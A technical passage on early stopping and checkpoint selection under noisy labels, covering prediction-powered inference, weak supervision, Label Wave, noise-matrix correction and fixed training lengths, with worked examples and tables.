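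### Correcting a large noisy validation score

A practitioner with 20,000 noisy validation labels and 300 clean ones might still want to use the noisy ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a large set of easily obtained, possibly biased values with a small set of accurate ones. Survey statisticians have long estimated averages this way, using what they call the "difference estimator".

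For a checkpoint's accuracy, let s be 1 if its prediction matches the clean label and 0 otherwise, and let s̃ be the same score against the noisy label. The estimate is

(average of s̃ over the N noisy examples) + (average of s − s̃ over the n clean examples).

The second average measures the error in the noisy score, and adding it removes the bias. Suppose a checkpoint has 66% accuracy on the noisy labels. If its accuracy on the relabelled examples is 24 points higher against the clean labels than against the noisy ones, the estimate is 90%. For regression, the same method adds the average difference between clean and noisy squared error.

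The estimate is unbiased however bad the noisy labels are, but it doesn't always reduce the number of clean labels needed. Its variance is Var(s̃)/N + Var(s − s̃)/n, compared with Var(s)/n for the clean labels alone. When N is large, the estimate needs fewer clean labels only if Var(s − s̃) is smaller than Var(s), so the clean and noisy scores must rarely differ.

To deal with this, *PPI++* (2023) multiplies both noisy averages by a tuning weight λ estimated from the data. At λ = 1 the estimate includes the full correction, and at λ = 0 it ignores the noisy labels. With the best λ and a large N, the number of clean labels needed falls by a share equal to the squared correlation between s and s̃. Chen, Guo and Li recommend this as a rule of thumb for planning.

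For two classes and labels flipped at random, the formulas give the following requirements relative to using clean labels alone:

| Wrong labels | Checkpoint's clean accuracy | Clean labels needed, full correction | Clean labels needed, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 31% | 27% |
| 5% | 95% | 101% | 55% |
| 30% | 90% | 269% | 94% |

The last row describes the checkpoint with 66% noisy accuracy. With 300 clean labels, the full correction has a margin of error of 5.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for the clean labels alone.

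The best λ also has to be estimated from the small clean sample, and error in that estimate can outweigh the benefit of tuning. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate that, for normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation between clean and noisy scores is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 clean labels and 0.10 for 100. They also show that using the same clean labels to estimate both λ and the score can make confidence intervals too narrow. Splitting the clean sample avoids this but raises the required correlation.

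Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the labeller is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no unbiased method can reduce the number of clean labels needed by more than half. The theorem covers right-or-wrong scores and clean examples drawn at random. In tests on two language-model benchmarks with such scores, the possible reduction exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit also applies to crowdworkers, so it matters whenever a model has become better than its annotators.

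Without correction, such a labeller can reverse the ranking, just as the weak supervisor's labels gave its copy a higher score than a perfect student. The effect was less extreme when Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models using labels from Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of the benchmark questions correctly, but the ranking still changed considerably.

Noisy labels can reduce the number of clean labels needed by more when comparing two checkpoints than when measuring the accuracy of one. Chen, Guo and Li show that the reduction for a comparison depends on the correlation, across examples, between the checkpoints' difference under clean labels and their difference under noisy labels. With two classes and a share η of labels flipped at random, the squared correlation is about (1 − 2η)², so a comparison can need about 64% fewer clean labels at 10% noise and 16% fewer at 30% noise.

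When the corruption is systematic, comparing checkpoints on noisy labels can be misleading. For checkpoints A and C, the full correction would need about four times as many surveyed flats as using the survey alone, because C's advantage on the recorded areas is largest where its true errors are largest.

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to five image classifiers on ImageNet, using each classifier's confidence in its own prediction instead of noisy labels. The correction helped about as much as adding 50% more clean labels would have, and the tuned version ranked the classifiers more accurately than clean labels alone.

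The relabelled examples must be a random sample of the same population as the noisy ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must not come from a model trained on the relabelled examples. For early stopping, this means relabelling examples from the validation set rather than the training set, because a checkpoint may have memorised the training set's wrong labels.

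### Should clean labels go into training instead?

Training on clean labels can improve a model directly. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weaker Than You Think* that this is often a better use of the labels than validation. They studied weak supervision, in which training labels come from sources such as keyword rules. They tested five methods of training on weak labels, using eight English text datasets, and chose the settings and stopping point in three ways: with clean validation labels, with weak validation labels, and by picking settings at random without validation.

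All five methods were more accurate than the weak labels when the validation labels were clean, but with weak validation labels they were barely better than the weak labels and no better than with random settings. Early stopping on noisy validation labels had done much better in Toner and Storkey's comparison, but the noise there was mostly artificial, whereas here the same rules had labelled both the training and validation sets.

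A small clean set was enough for validation. Gains usually levelled off at about 30 examples per class, or 200 sentences for tasks that mark names in text. But as the clean set grew, training on it soon worked better than using it for validation. With fewer than five clean examples per class, COSINE, one of the best weak-supervision methods, beat a model trained only on the clean examples. On most of the classification tasks, the clean-only model matched COSINE at 10 to 20 examples per class. For marking names, this took 50 sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other.

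Using the clean labels for both checkpoint selection and training narrowed the differences between methods. The simplest approach was to train on the weak labels, choose a checkpoint with the clean ones, and then continue training on the clean ones. It matched or beat the more elaborate methods. With 50 clean examples per class, however, training on the weak labels first added less than one point on six of the eight datasets.

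The choice of which examples had clean labels also mattered. Results were best when about half of the clean labels agreed with the weak ones, and much worse when more than 70% did. A clean label that contradicts the rule gives the model evidence against it, while one that agrees may reinforce it.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the earlier datasets were too easy. They looked for the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on those labels alone matches training on both clean and weak labels. It was below 200 on four of six older datasets, which confirms the earlier result. It was above 1,000 on two of their new tasks, sorting bank queries into 77 types and product reviews into 31.

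Better rules also moved the crossover. For a dataset on how chemicals and proteins interact, the researchers rewrote the rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, and the crossover rose from about 800 labels to 1,600 as measured by the F1 score. The table compares training on clean labels alone with training on weak labels first. The first two tasks show accuracy and the third shows F1:

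| Task | Clean labels | Clean only | Weak, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and proteins, new rules | 100 | 50.4% | 62.5% |
| Chemicals and proteins, new rules | 803 | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| Voice-assistant requests, 18 types | 127 | 75.3% | 81.1% |
| Voice-assistant requests, 18 types | 1,016 | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| Unfair contract terms | 50 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Unfair contract terms | 200 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

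The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhu, Shen and colleagues counted labels per class, and 1,000 labels for 77 types of bank query is only about 13 per class. Zhang and colleagues also used clean labels to decide when to stop training on the weak ones, so their results don't show that weak supervision works without clean validation. Their crossover points don't count the clean examples they studied when writing rules, such as 250 for the product reviews. But their results do show that weak labels remain valuable when a task has many or very rare classes and experts write the rules carefully.

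Xu and colleagues offer a formula that helps explain why the crossover varies so much. Suppose that training on n clean labels leaves an avoidable error of αn^(−β), while training on unlimited weak labels leaves an avoidable error of δ. The two are equal at

n* = (α/δ)^(1/β).

If β is ½, halving the error of the weak labels quadruples the crossover. The crossover is also higher for harder tasks, because a model trained only on clean labels starts with a larger error.

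In their experiments on medical images, adding weak labels made the models worse once there were more than 20 to 50 expert labels for skin lesions, about 100 for tissue slides, or 250 to 500 for chest X-rays. With the main labelling model, AUC fell by up to 0.14. Systematic errors did more harm than random errors at the same rate on the skin and tissue images, but less on the X-rays. The X-ray labeller marked only whether a scan looked abnormal, which still gave some information about many diseases.

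Xu and colleagues turn this into a rule that needs only 10 to 50 clean validation labels. The practitioner trains one model on the other expert labels and compares its AUC with the weak labeller's. Weak labels are worth adding only if the labeller's AUC is higher. The rule was right in 39 of 42 settings, including all 30 in which weak labels made a statistically significant difference.

When a model is trained from scratch, clean labels can help more outside the training set than in it. *CAVA* (2026) studies complementary labels, which name a class that an image does not belong to, and uses 2,000 clean labels to judge the value of each training example. This method reached 91.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.5% for a new network trained directly on the 2,000 labels and 88.8% for one trained on 10,000. The text models of Zhu, Shen and colleagues had already been trained on large amounts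 of text, so they could make much better use of a few clean labels.

### Validation labels from another imperfect source

If clean labels are too expensive, validating on labels from a different source may still identify the right checkpoint. The new labels can contain errors, as long as these are unrelated to the errors the model has learned. If b_v(x) is the bias of the new validation labels, the measured gap between checkpoints s and t is off by 2E[(h_s − h_t)b_v]. When this term is zero, a large enough validation set ranks the two correctly, however inaccurate the labels are.

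Suppose tax records also list the area of every flat. The listed area is 6 m² too high for a quarter of the flats because of sloping ceilings, and 6 m² too low for another quarter because of missing hallways. If these mistakes are unrelated to balconies and to the checkpoints' other errors, together they add 18 to every checkpoint's score, so checkpoint A again comes first.

If the tax office also counts part of each balcony, the ranking can change. The table leaves out the constants that are the same for every checkpoint:

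| Checkpoint | Clean error | Score if the records count no balcony area | Score if they count a quarter | Score if they count all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 21.5 | 21.5 | 9 | −28.5 |
| C | 54 | 54 | 29 | −46 |
| D | 62 | 62 | 37 | −38 |

If we validate on records that count a quarter of each balcony, we stop at B. This is not the best stopping point, but its clean error is less than half that of C, where we would stop if we validated on the agent's own figures. A validation source that shares some of the training bias can therefore still be better than one that shares all of it. The same calculation applies if the tax office copied the agent's figures for a random quarter of the flats with balconies.

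The new source's average error also matters. If the source overstates every flat's area by the same amount, it favours checkpoints that overestimate areas on average. A few clean labels are enough to estimate this constant error and subtract it.

In the weak-to-strong classification example, the student's early checkpoint was right 82.4% of the time and its late one 73.9%, but the late checkpoint agreed more with the supervisor that had labelled its training data. A second labeller would rank the two checkpoints correctly, even if it too were right only 70% of the time, as long as its mistakes were unrelated to those of the supervisor and the student. It would agree with the early checkpoint on 63.0% of examples and with the late one on 59.6%.

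A small clean sample can test whether two labellers' mistakes are independent. If each is wrong on 30% of examples, both would be wrong on 9% by chance. A much higher overlap means they share errors, which is likely if they followed the same instructions or found the same cases confusing.

Splitting a dataset by annotator is a simple way to get partly independent validation labels. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) tested language models on examples from annotators who had contributed none of the training data, and found evidence of annotator bias in two of three datasets. The paper recommends using different annotators for training and test data. Its annotators wrote the examples as well as labelling them, so the models could also learn their writing habits.

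*You Are What You Annotate* (2023) trained models that represent individual annotators on labels from 70% of the annotators and tested them on the other 30%. On most of the datasets with many annotators, performance fell little or not at all, but one method did much worse on sentiment analysis. A small drop doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because the new annotators may make the same mistakes as the old ones. These experiments measured how well models transfer to new annotators, so they don't show how much splitting the data by annotator would improve the choice of checkpoint.

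## Can a stopping point be chosen without clean labels?

Some practitioners have neither clean labels nor a second source of labels for validation. A dataset with systematic corruption is identical to a correct dataset for a different target, so any stopping rule they use depends on an assumption about the noise or about how networks learn. They can monitor the network's predictions during training, correct the validation score for known error rates, or fix the length of training in advance.

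### Counting changed predictions

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, introduced a rule called Label Wave that needs no validation set. It uses only the class that the network predicts for each training example:

1. After every epoch, count the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
2. Average this count over the last k epochs to smooth out chance fluctuations.
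3. Save the checkpoint whenever the average reaches a new low.
4. Stop when the average has gone p epochs in a row without a new low, and return the last saved checkpoint.

Here is an invented run with 10,000 training examples, k = 2 and p = 3:

| Epoch | Changed predictions | Average of the last two counts | Epochs since the lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,400 | – | – |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1,950 | 0 |
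| 4 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 0 |
| 5 | 700 | 850 | 0 |
| 6 | 760 | 730 | 0 |
| 7 | 1,100 | 930 | 1 |
| 8 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 2 |
| 9 | 1,700 | 1,600 | 3 (stop) |

The rule returns the checkpoint from epoch 6. Without smoothing it would have returned epoch 5, so averaging costs a short delay.

Label Wave assumes that predictions become less stable at about the time clean error starts to rise. Yuan and colleagues observed this in an image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. While the network learned the common patterns, the number of predictions that changed each epoch fell. When it began to fit the wrong labels, its predictions for correctly labelled images became unstable too, and fewer than half of those images kept a correct prediction for eight epochs in a row. Later, the number of changes fell again as the network settled on the recorded label for each image. Label Wave uses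 the first minimum in this number because the lowest value in the whole run may come after the network has memorised the noise.

The chosen checkpoint's accuracy was within one percentage point of the best in the run at noise rates from 20% to 80%, for both symmetric and instance-dependent noise. The gap was 0.25 points on CIFAR-10N, which has human labelling errors, and 0.44 points on Clothing1M.

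Label Wave also lets the network train on all the data. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, it reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78.9% when a fifth of the data was held out for validation. About two thirds of the difference probably comes from the extra training data, since even the best checkpoint in the runs with held-out data reached only about 80.0%.

The rule may find no useful minimum if few labels are wrong or if strong regularisation (any technique that discourages overfitting) prevents the unstable phase. Yuan and colleagues argue that early stopping may be unnecessary in those cases.

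### Correcting the validation score

A practitioner who knows how often annotators confuse each pair of classes can correct the score on a noisy validation set. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, write these rates as a noise matrix T, whose entry T_ij is the probability that an example of class i is labeled j. The method assumes that the rates depend only on the true class.

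Let ℓ be the list of a prediction's losses under each possible correct class. Backward correction replaces this list with T⁻¹ℓ and uses the entry for the recorded label. Averaging over the noisy labels multiplies the new list by T, which gives T × T⁻¹ℓ = ℓ, so the corrected loss is an unbiased estimate of the clean loss.

Suppose half the validation photographs show wolves and half show dogs. Annotators label 40% of the wolves "dog" and 10% of the dogs "wolf":

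| Correct class | Labelled "wolf" | Labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If a wrong prediction costs 1 and a correct one costs 0, inverting the matrix gives these corrected costs:

| Prediction | Cost if the label is "wolf" | Cost if the label is "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Dog | 1.8 | −0.2 |

The average loss for a wolf is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0 if the model calls it a wolf and 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 1 if the model calls it a dog. For dogs, too, the average loss is 0 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one.

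Now compare two checkpoints. E misclassifies 10% of the dogs and no wolves, while F misclassifies 30% of the wolves and no dogs. Their expected scores depend on the matrix that the practitioner uses:

| Score | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 5% | 15% |
| Noisy error, uncorrected | 29% | 28% |
| Corrected with the true matrix | 5% | 15% |
| Corrected as if 30% of wolves and 10% of dogs were mislabelled | 13.3% | 18.3% |
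| Corrected as if 25% of each were mislabelled | 8% | 6% |

F scores better without correction, although it makes three times as many mistakes. Correcting with the true matrix gives the better score to the right checkpoint. So does correcting with a matrix that understates the label error rate for wolves by ten points, although the resulting estimates are too high. The last matrix has the right overall noise rate of 25% but spreads it evenly over the two classes, and F scores better again.

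Correction also makes the score less precise, because the loss on a single example can now range from −0.8 to 1.8. Measuring E's error to a given precision takes about 15 times as many noisy labels as clean ones. Precision falls further as the rows of T become more alike. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix, which represents labels without noise, and inverting the mixture. This makes the score more stable but reintroduces some bias.

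If the noise depends on the input, even a matrix with the right averages can mislead. Suppose the mislabelled 40% of wolves are exactly those photographed beside a fence. The matrix stays the same, and a perfect model still has a corrected error of 0%. A model that calls every wolf beside a fence a dog has a clean error of 20%, but its corrected error is −28%. The correction has widened this worse model's lead over the perfect one from 20 points to 28. A clearly negative error rate on a large validation set at least proves that the matrix doesn't describe the noise, because a true error rate can't be negative.

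The matrix usually has to come from a relabelled sample or be estimated from the noisy data. Patrini and colleagues prove that it can be estimated from the noisy data if every class has some "perfect examples", inputs that certainly belong to it, and the network models the noisy label probabilities accurately. If the network gives an unmistakable wolf a 60% chance of the label "wolf" and a 40% chance of "dog", those numbers are the first row of T. With the fence errors, however, an unmistakable wolf in a forest always has the label "wolf", so the method could estimate that annotators never mislabel wolves. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* notes that real datasets often lack such reliable examples.

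Some practitioners instead use the matrix of noise rates during training, hoping they won't need to stop early. Forward correction multiplies the network's predicted class probabilities by this matrix and compares the result with the recorded labels. With unlimited data, the best model under this loss is also the best model for clean labels. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, gave the method the true matrix and trained for a long time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy peaked early and then fell to the level of training without correction.

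Feng and colleagues attribute the fall to finite data. When a network can fit each example separately, it minimises the corrected loss by assigning all its probability to the class most likely to have produced that example's label. With the matrix for wolves and dogs, that class always matches the recorded label, so the network memorises the same errors as before. Toner and Storkey's results are consistent with this explanation. On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, forward correction with the true matrix ended at 54.4% accuracy, compared with 70.6% when they stopped early using noisy validation labels.

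The network never trained on the held-out labels, so memorisation doesn't bias a corrected score on them. Backward correction can therefore still help choose a stopping point when forward correction has failed to prevent overfitting. Toner and Storkey caution that its value depends on an accurate noise transition matrix and is limited when error rates vary between inputs.

### Stopping at the peak of prediction complexity

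Baygorrea and Gomes tested a stopping rule based on the network's confidence. For each training example, they computed the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which measures uncertainty, and multiplied it by a measure of how far those probabilities are from uniform. The product, called statistical complexity, is zero when the network considers all classes equally likely and also when it is certain of one class. With ten classes, it is highest when the most probable class has a probability of about 0.76 and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine.

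The average complexity over the training set rises and then falls. Stopping at its peak assumes that the model's confidence passes through a middle range just before memorisation begins.

The study compared this rule with noisy validation and Label Wave on MNIST, with wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine digits. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy each rule lost relative to the best epoch, averaged over ten runs:

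| Stopping rule | No noise | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy validation, 5,000 labels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Noisy validation, 1,000 labels | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Noisy validation, 500 labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave, no smoothing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Label Wave, average of three epochs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
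| Complexity peak | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| No early stopping (200 epochs) | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |

The size of the validation set mattered little up to 60% noise. At 80%, using 5,000 labels instead of 500 reduced the accuracy loss from 3.8 points to 0.8. Smoothing hurt Label Wave most at 80% noise, because it delayed stopping and accuracy fell quickly after its peak. Averaging over five epochs lost 5.6 points.

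The complexity rule worked as well as the others at 20% and 40% noise but failed at higher rates. With 80% noise, the best epoch was around the third, but complexity peaked around the 32nd. The network was too uncertain at first to reach the middle range of confidence, and became more confident mainly by memorising.

The extra runs on Fashion-MNIST and with pairwise noise (called "pair-flip" in the study) gave these average losses. Label Wave again used no smoothing:

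| Dataset and noise | No early stopping | Complexity peak | Noisy validation, 1,000 labels | Label Wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, uniform, 20% to 80% | 40.3 | 22.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, uniform, 20% to 80% | 35.7 | 18.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, pairwise, 10% to 40% | 18.2 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pairwise, 20% and 40% | 20.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Under pairwise noise, the complexity rule stopped too early. The network became confident almost immediately, and complexity usually peaked in the first or second epoch.

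Noisy validation and Label Wave performed about equally well, so the choice between them may depend on whether a practitioner can spare data for validation. In this study the validation images came from the test set, so using them didn't reduce the training data. The comparison also slightly favors Label Wave, because Baygorrea and Gomes chose the version without smoothing from 16 candidate rules using clean labels, which a practitioner in this situation wouldn't have.

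### Errors that cause no disturbance

Label Wave and the complexity rule depend on signs that memorisation has begun, but these signs may not appear when the network learns a systematic error together with the true pattern.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, every landed aircraft had the label "automobile". These images make up 2.7% of the training set, or 1,350 of 50,000. If the network assigns them to the wrong class from the first epochs, their predictions never change again, which lowers the count of prediction changes. Even if the network first recognised them as aircraft and switched over five epochs, that would add only 270 changes per epoch, which ordinary changes elsewhere in the training set could easily hide.

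The same problem appears in the regression example with two learning rates, where the recorded target was u + 0.5v instead of u. Label Wave counts changes of class, so a version for regression would have to measure how far the predictions move. Their mean squared speed at time t is

r²e^(−2rt) + 0.25s²e^(−2st),

where r and s are the rates for the signal and the bias. Both terms fall throughout training, so the speed has no minimum before the end. In the run that learned the signal ten times as fast as the bias, the best stopping point was near t = 2.7, but nothing in the movement of the predictions marks it.

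If the network learns the bias late and suddenly, Label Wave could have an advantage over noisy validation. When many predictions switch to the labellers' mistakes, the noisy validation score improves, but Label Wave's count of changed predictions rises. In the weak-to-strong experiments, large students lost accuracy partway through an epoch as they learned their supervisor's errors. Label Wave can count changes at intervals shorter than an epoch, so it might have stopped some of those runs in time. But the count can also rise when the network suddenly learns something true, so a late rise doesn't show that the network is learning the bias.

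Baygorrea and Gomes didn't test any of this. They added all the label errors artificially, with a probability that depended only on the class, so no group of similar images was more likely to be mislabelled than the rest of its class. Pairwise noise changes labels from each class to one particular other class, but at rates up to 40% the correct label was still the most common one in every class.

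Yuan and colleagues covered a wider range of label noise, including instance-dependent noise. The usual way to generate such noise is to compare each image's features with randomly drawn directions, which sets the image's probability of receiving each wrong label. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* points out that the resulting errors may not resemble those of human experts. Its alternative is to train a network on clean data and draw wrong labels from the classes with the highest predicted probabilities.

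The results for instance-dependent noise also show that a rule can find nearly the best stopping point even when that point has low accuracy. With 80% of labels wrong, Label Wave chose a checkpoint with 20.1% accuracy, and the best in the run had 20.6%. Under symmetric noise at the same rate, the figures were 37.1% and 37.5%.

Clothing1M almost certainly contains systematic errors, such as the leather jackets mostly labeled "trench coat". The checkpoint Label Wave chose on this dataset reached 70.1% accuracy, and the best checkpoint reached 70.6%. If the network learned to mislabel those jackets in its first epochs, both checkpoints made the mistake, so you can't detect it from the small gap between them. Yuan and colleagues didn't deliberately mislabel a whole subclass and check whether Label Wave stopped before the network learned the error.

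### Fixing the length of training in advance

A practitioner can also fix the number of epochs before training and return the last checkpoint. According to Toner and Storkey, most papers that introduce noise-robust loss functions do this. Validation labels then have no influence on the choice of checkpoint, so the choice doesn't favour checkpoints that reproduce the labellers' errors. This method needs no validation set, so the network can train on all the data.

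Choosing a training length without clean labels assumes that the length suits the speeds at which the network will learn the signal and the label errors. If the network learns the signal much faster than the errors, the length doesn't have to be very accurate. In the regression example with r = 1 and s = 0.1, any length above about 0.7 gives a lower clean error than noisy early stopping, although the best length is 2.7. If the network learns the errors much faster than the signal, a short run is harmful, because the clean error falls throughout training.

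For unpredictable noise, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's results support a long fixed run in some cases. They trained most of their networks for 1,500 epochs, and the large, deep ones hardly got worse after fitting all the random labels. Baygorrea and Gomes's small MNIST network needed a short run, because its best epoch averaged between the third and the sixth at noise rates from 20% to 80%. With clean labels the best epoch was around the 109th, but stopping after the first lost only 1.9 points. A preset length of about five epochs would have worked fairly well at all these noise rates, but only someone with clean labels could have known that.

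Corrupted labels can also influence a fixed training length if someone used them to choose it. Suppose a practitioner tries lengths of 5, 10, 20 and 50 in the regression run that learns the signal faster, and keeps the one with the lowest noisy validation error. They would choose 50, which has the highest clean error of the four (0.247, compared with 0.039 for a length of 5). This is noisy early stopping with fewer checkpoints. Toner and Storkey discuss a method that trains a network's layers in stages, each for a preset number of epochs, and similarly ask how anyone could set those numbers without clean data.

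Tuning other settings can have the same effect as choosing when to stop. Toner and Storkey note that several papers that don't use early stopping, including the one by Patrini and colleagues, still tune their settings on a noisy validation set. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls the size of each gradient descent step. With small steps, doubling the learning rate moves the model about as far as doubling the number of epochs. A practitioner who fixes training at ten epochs but picks the learning rate by noisy validation error is therefore still choosing how far the model moves towards the biased solution.

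To avoid relying on the corrupted labels, the practitioner has to take both the training length and the learning rate from another source, such as an earlier project with clean labels and a similar network. However, the best training length for that project may not suit data with different errors.
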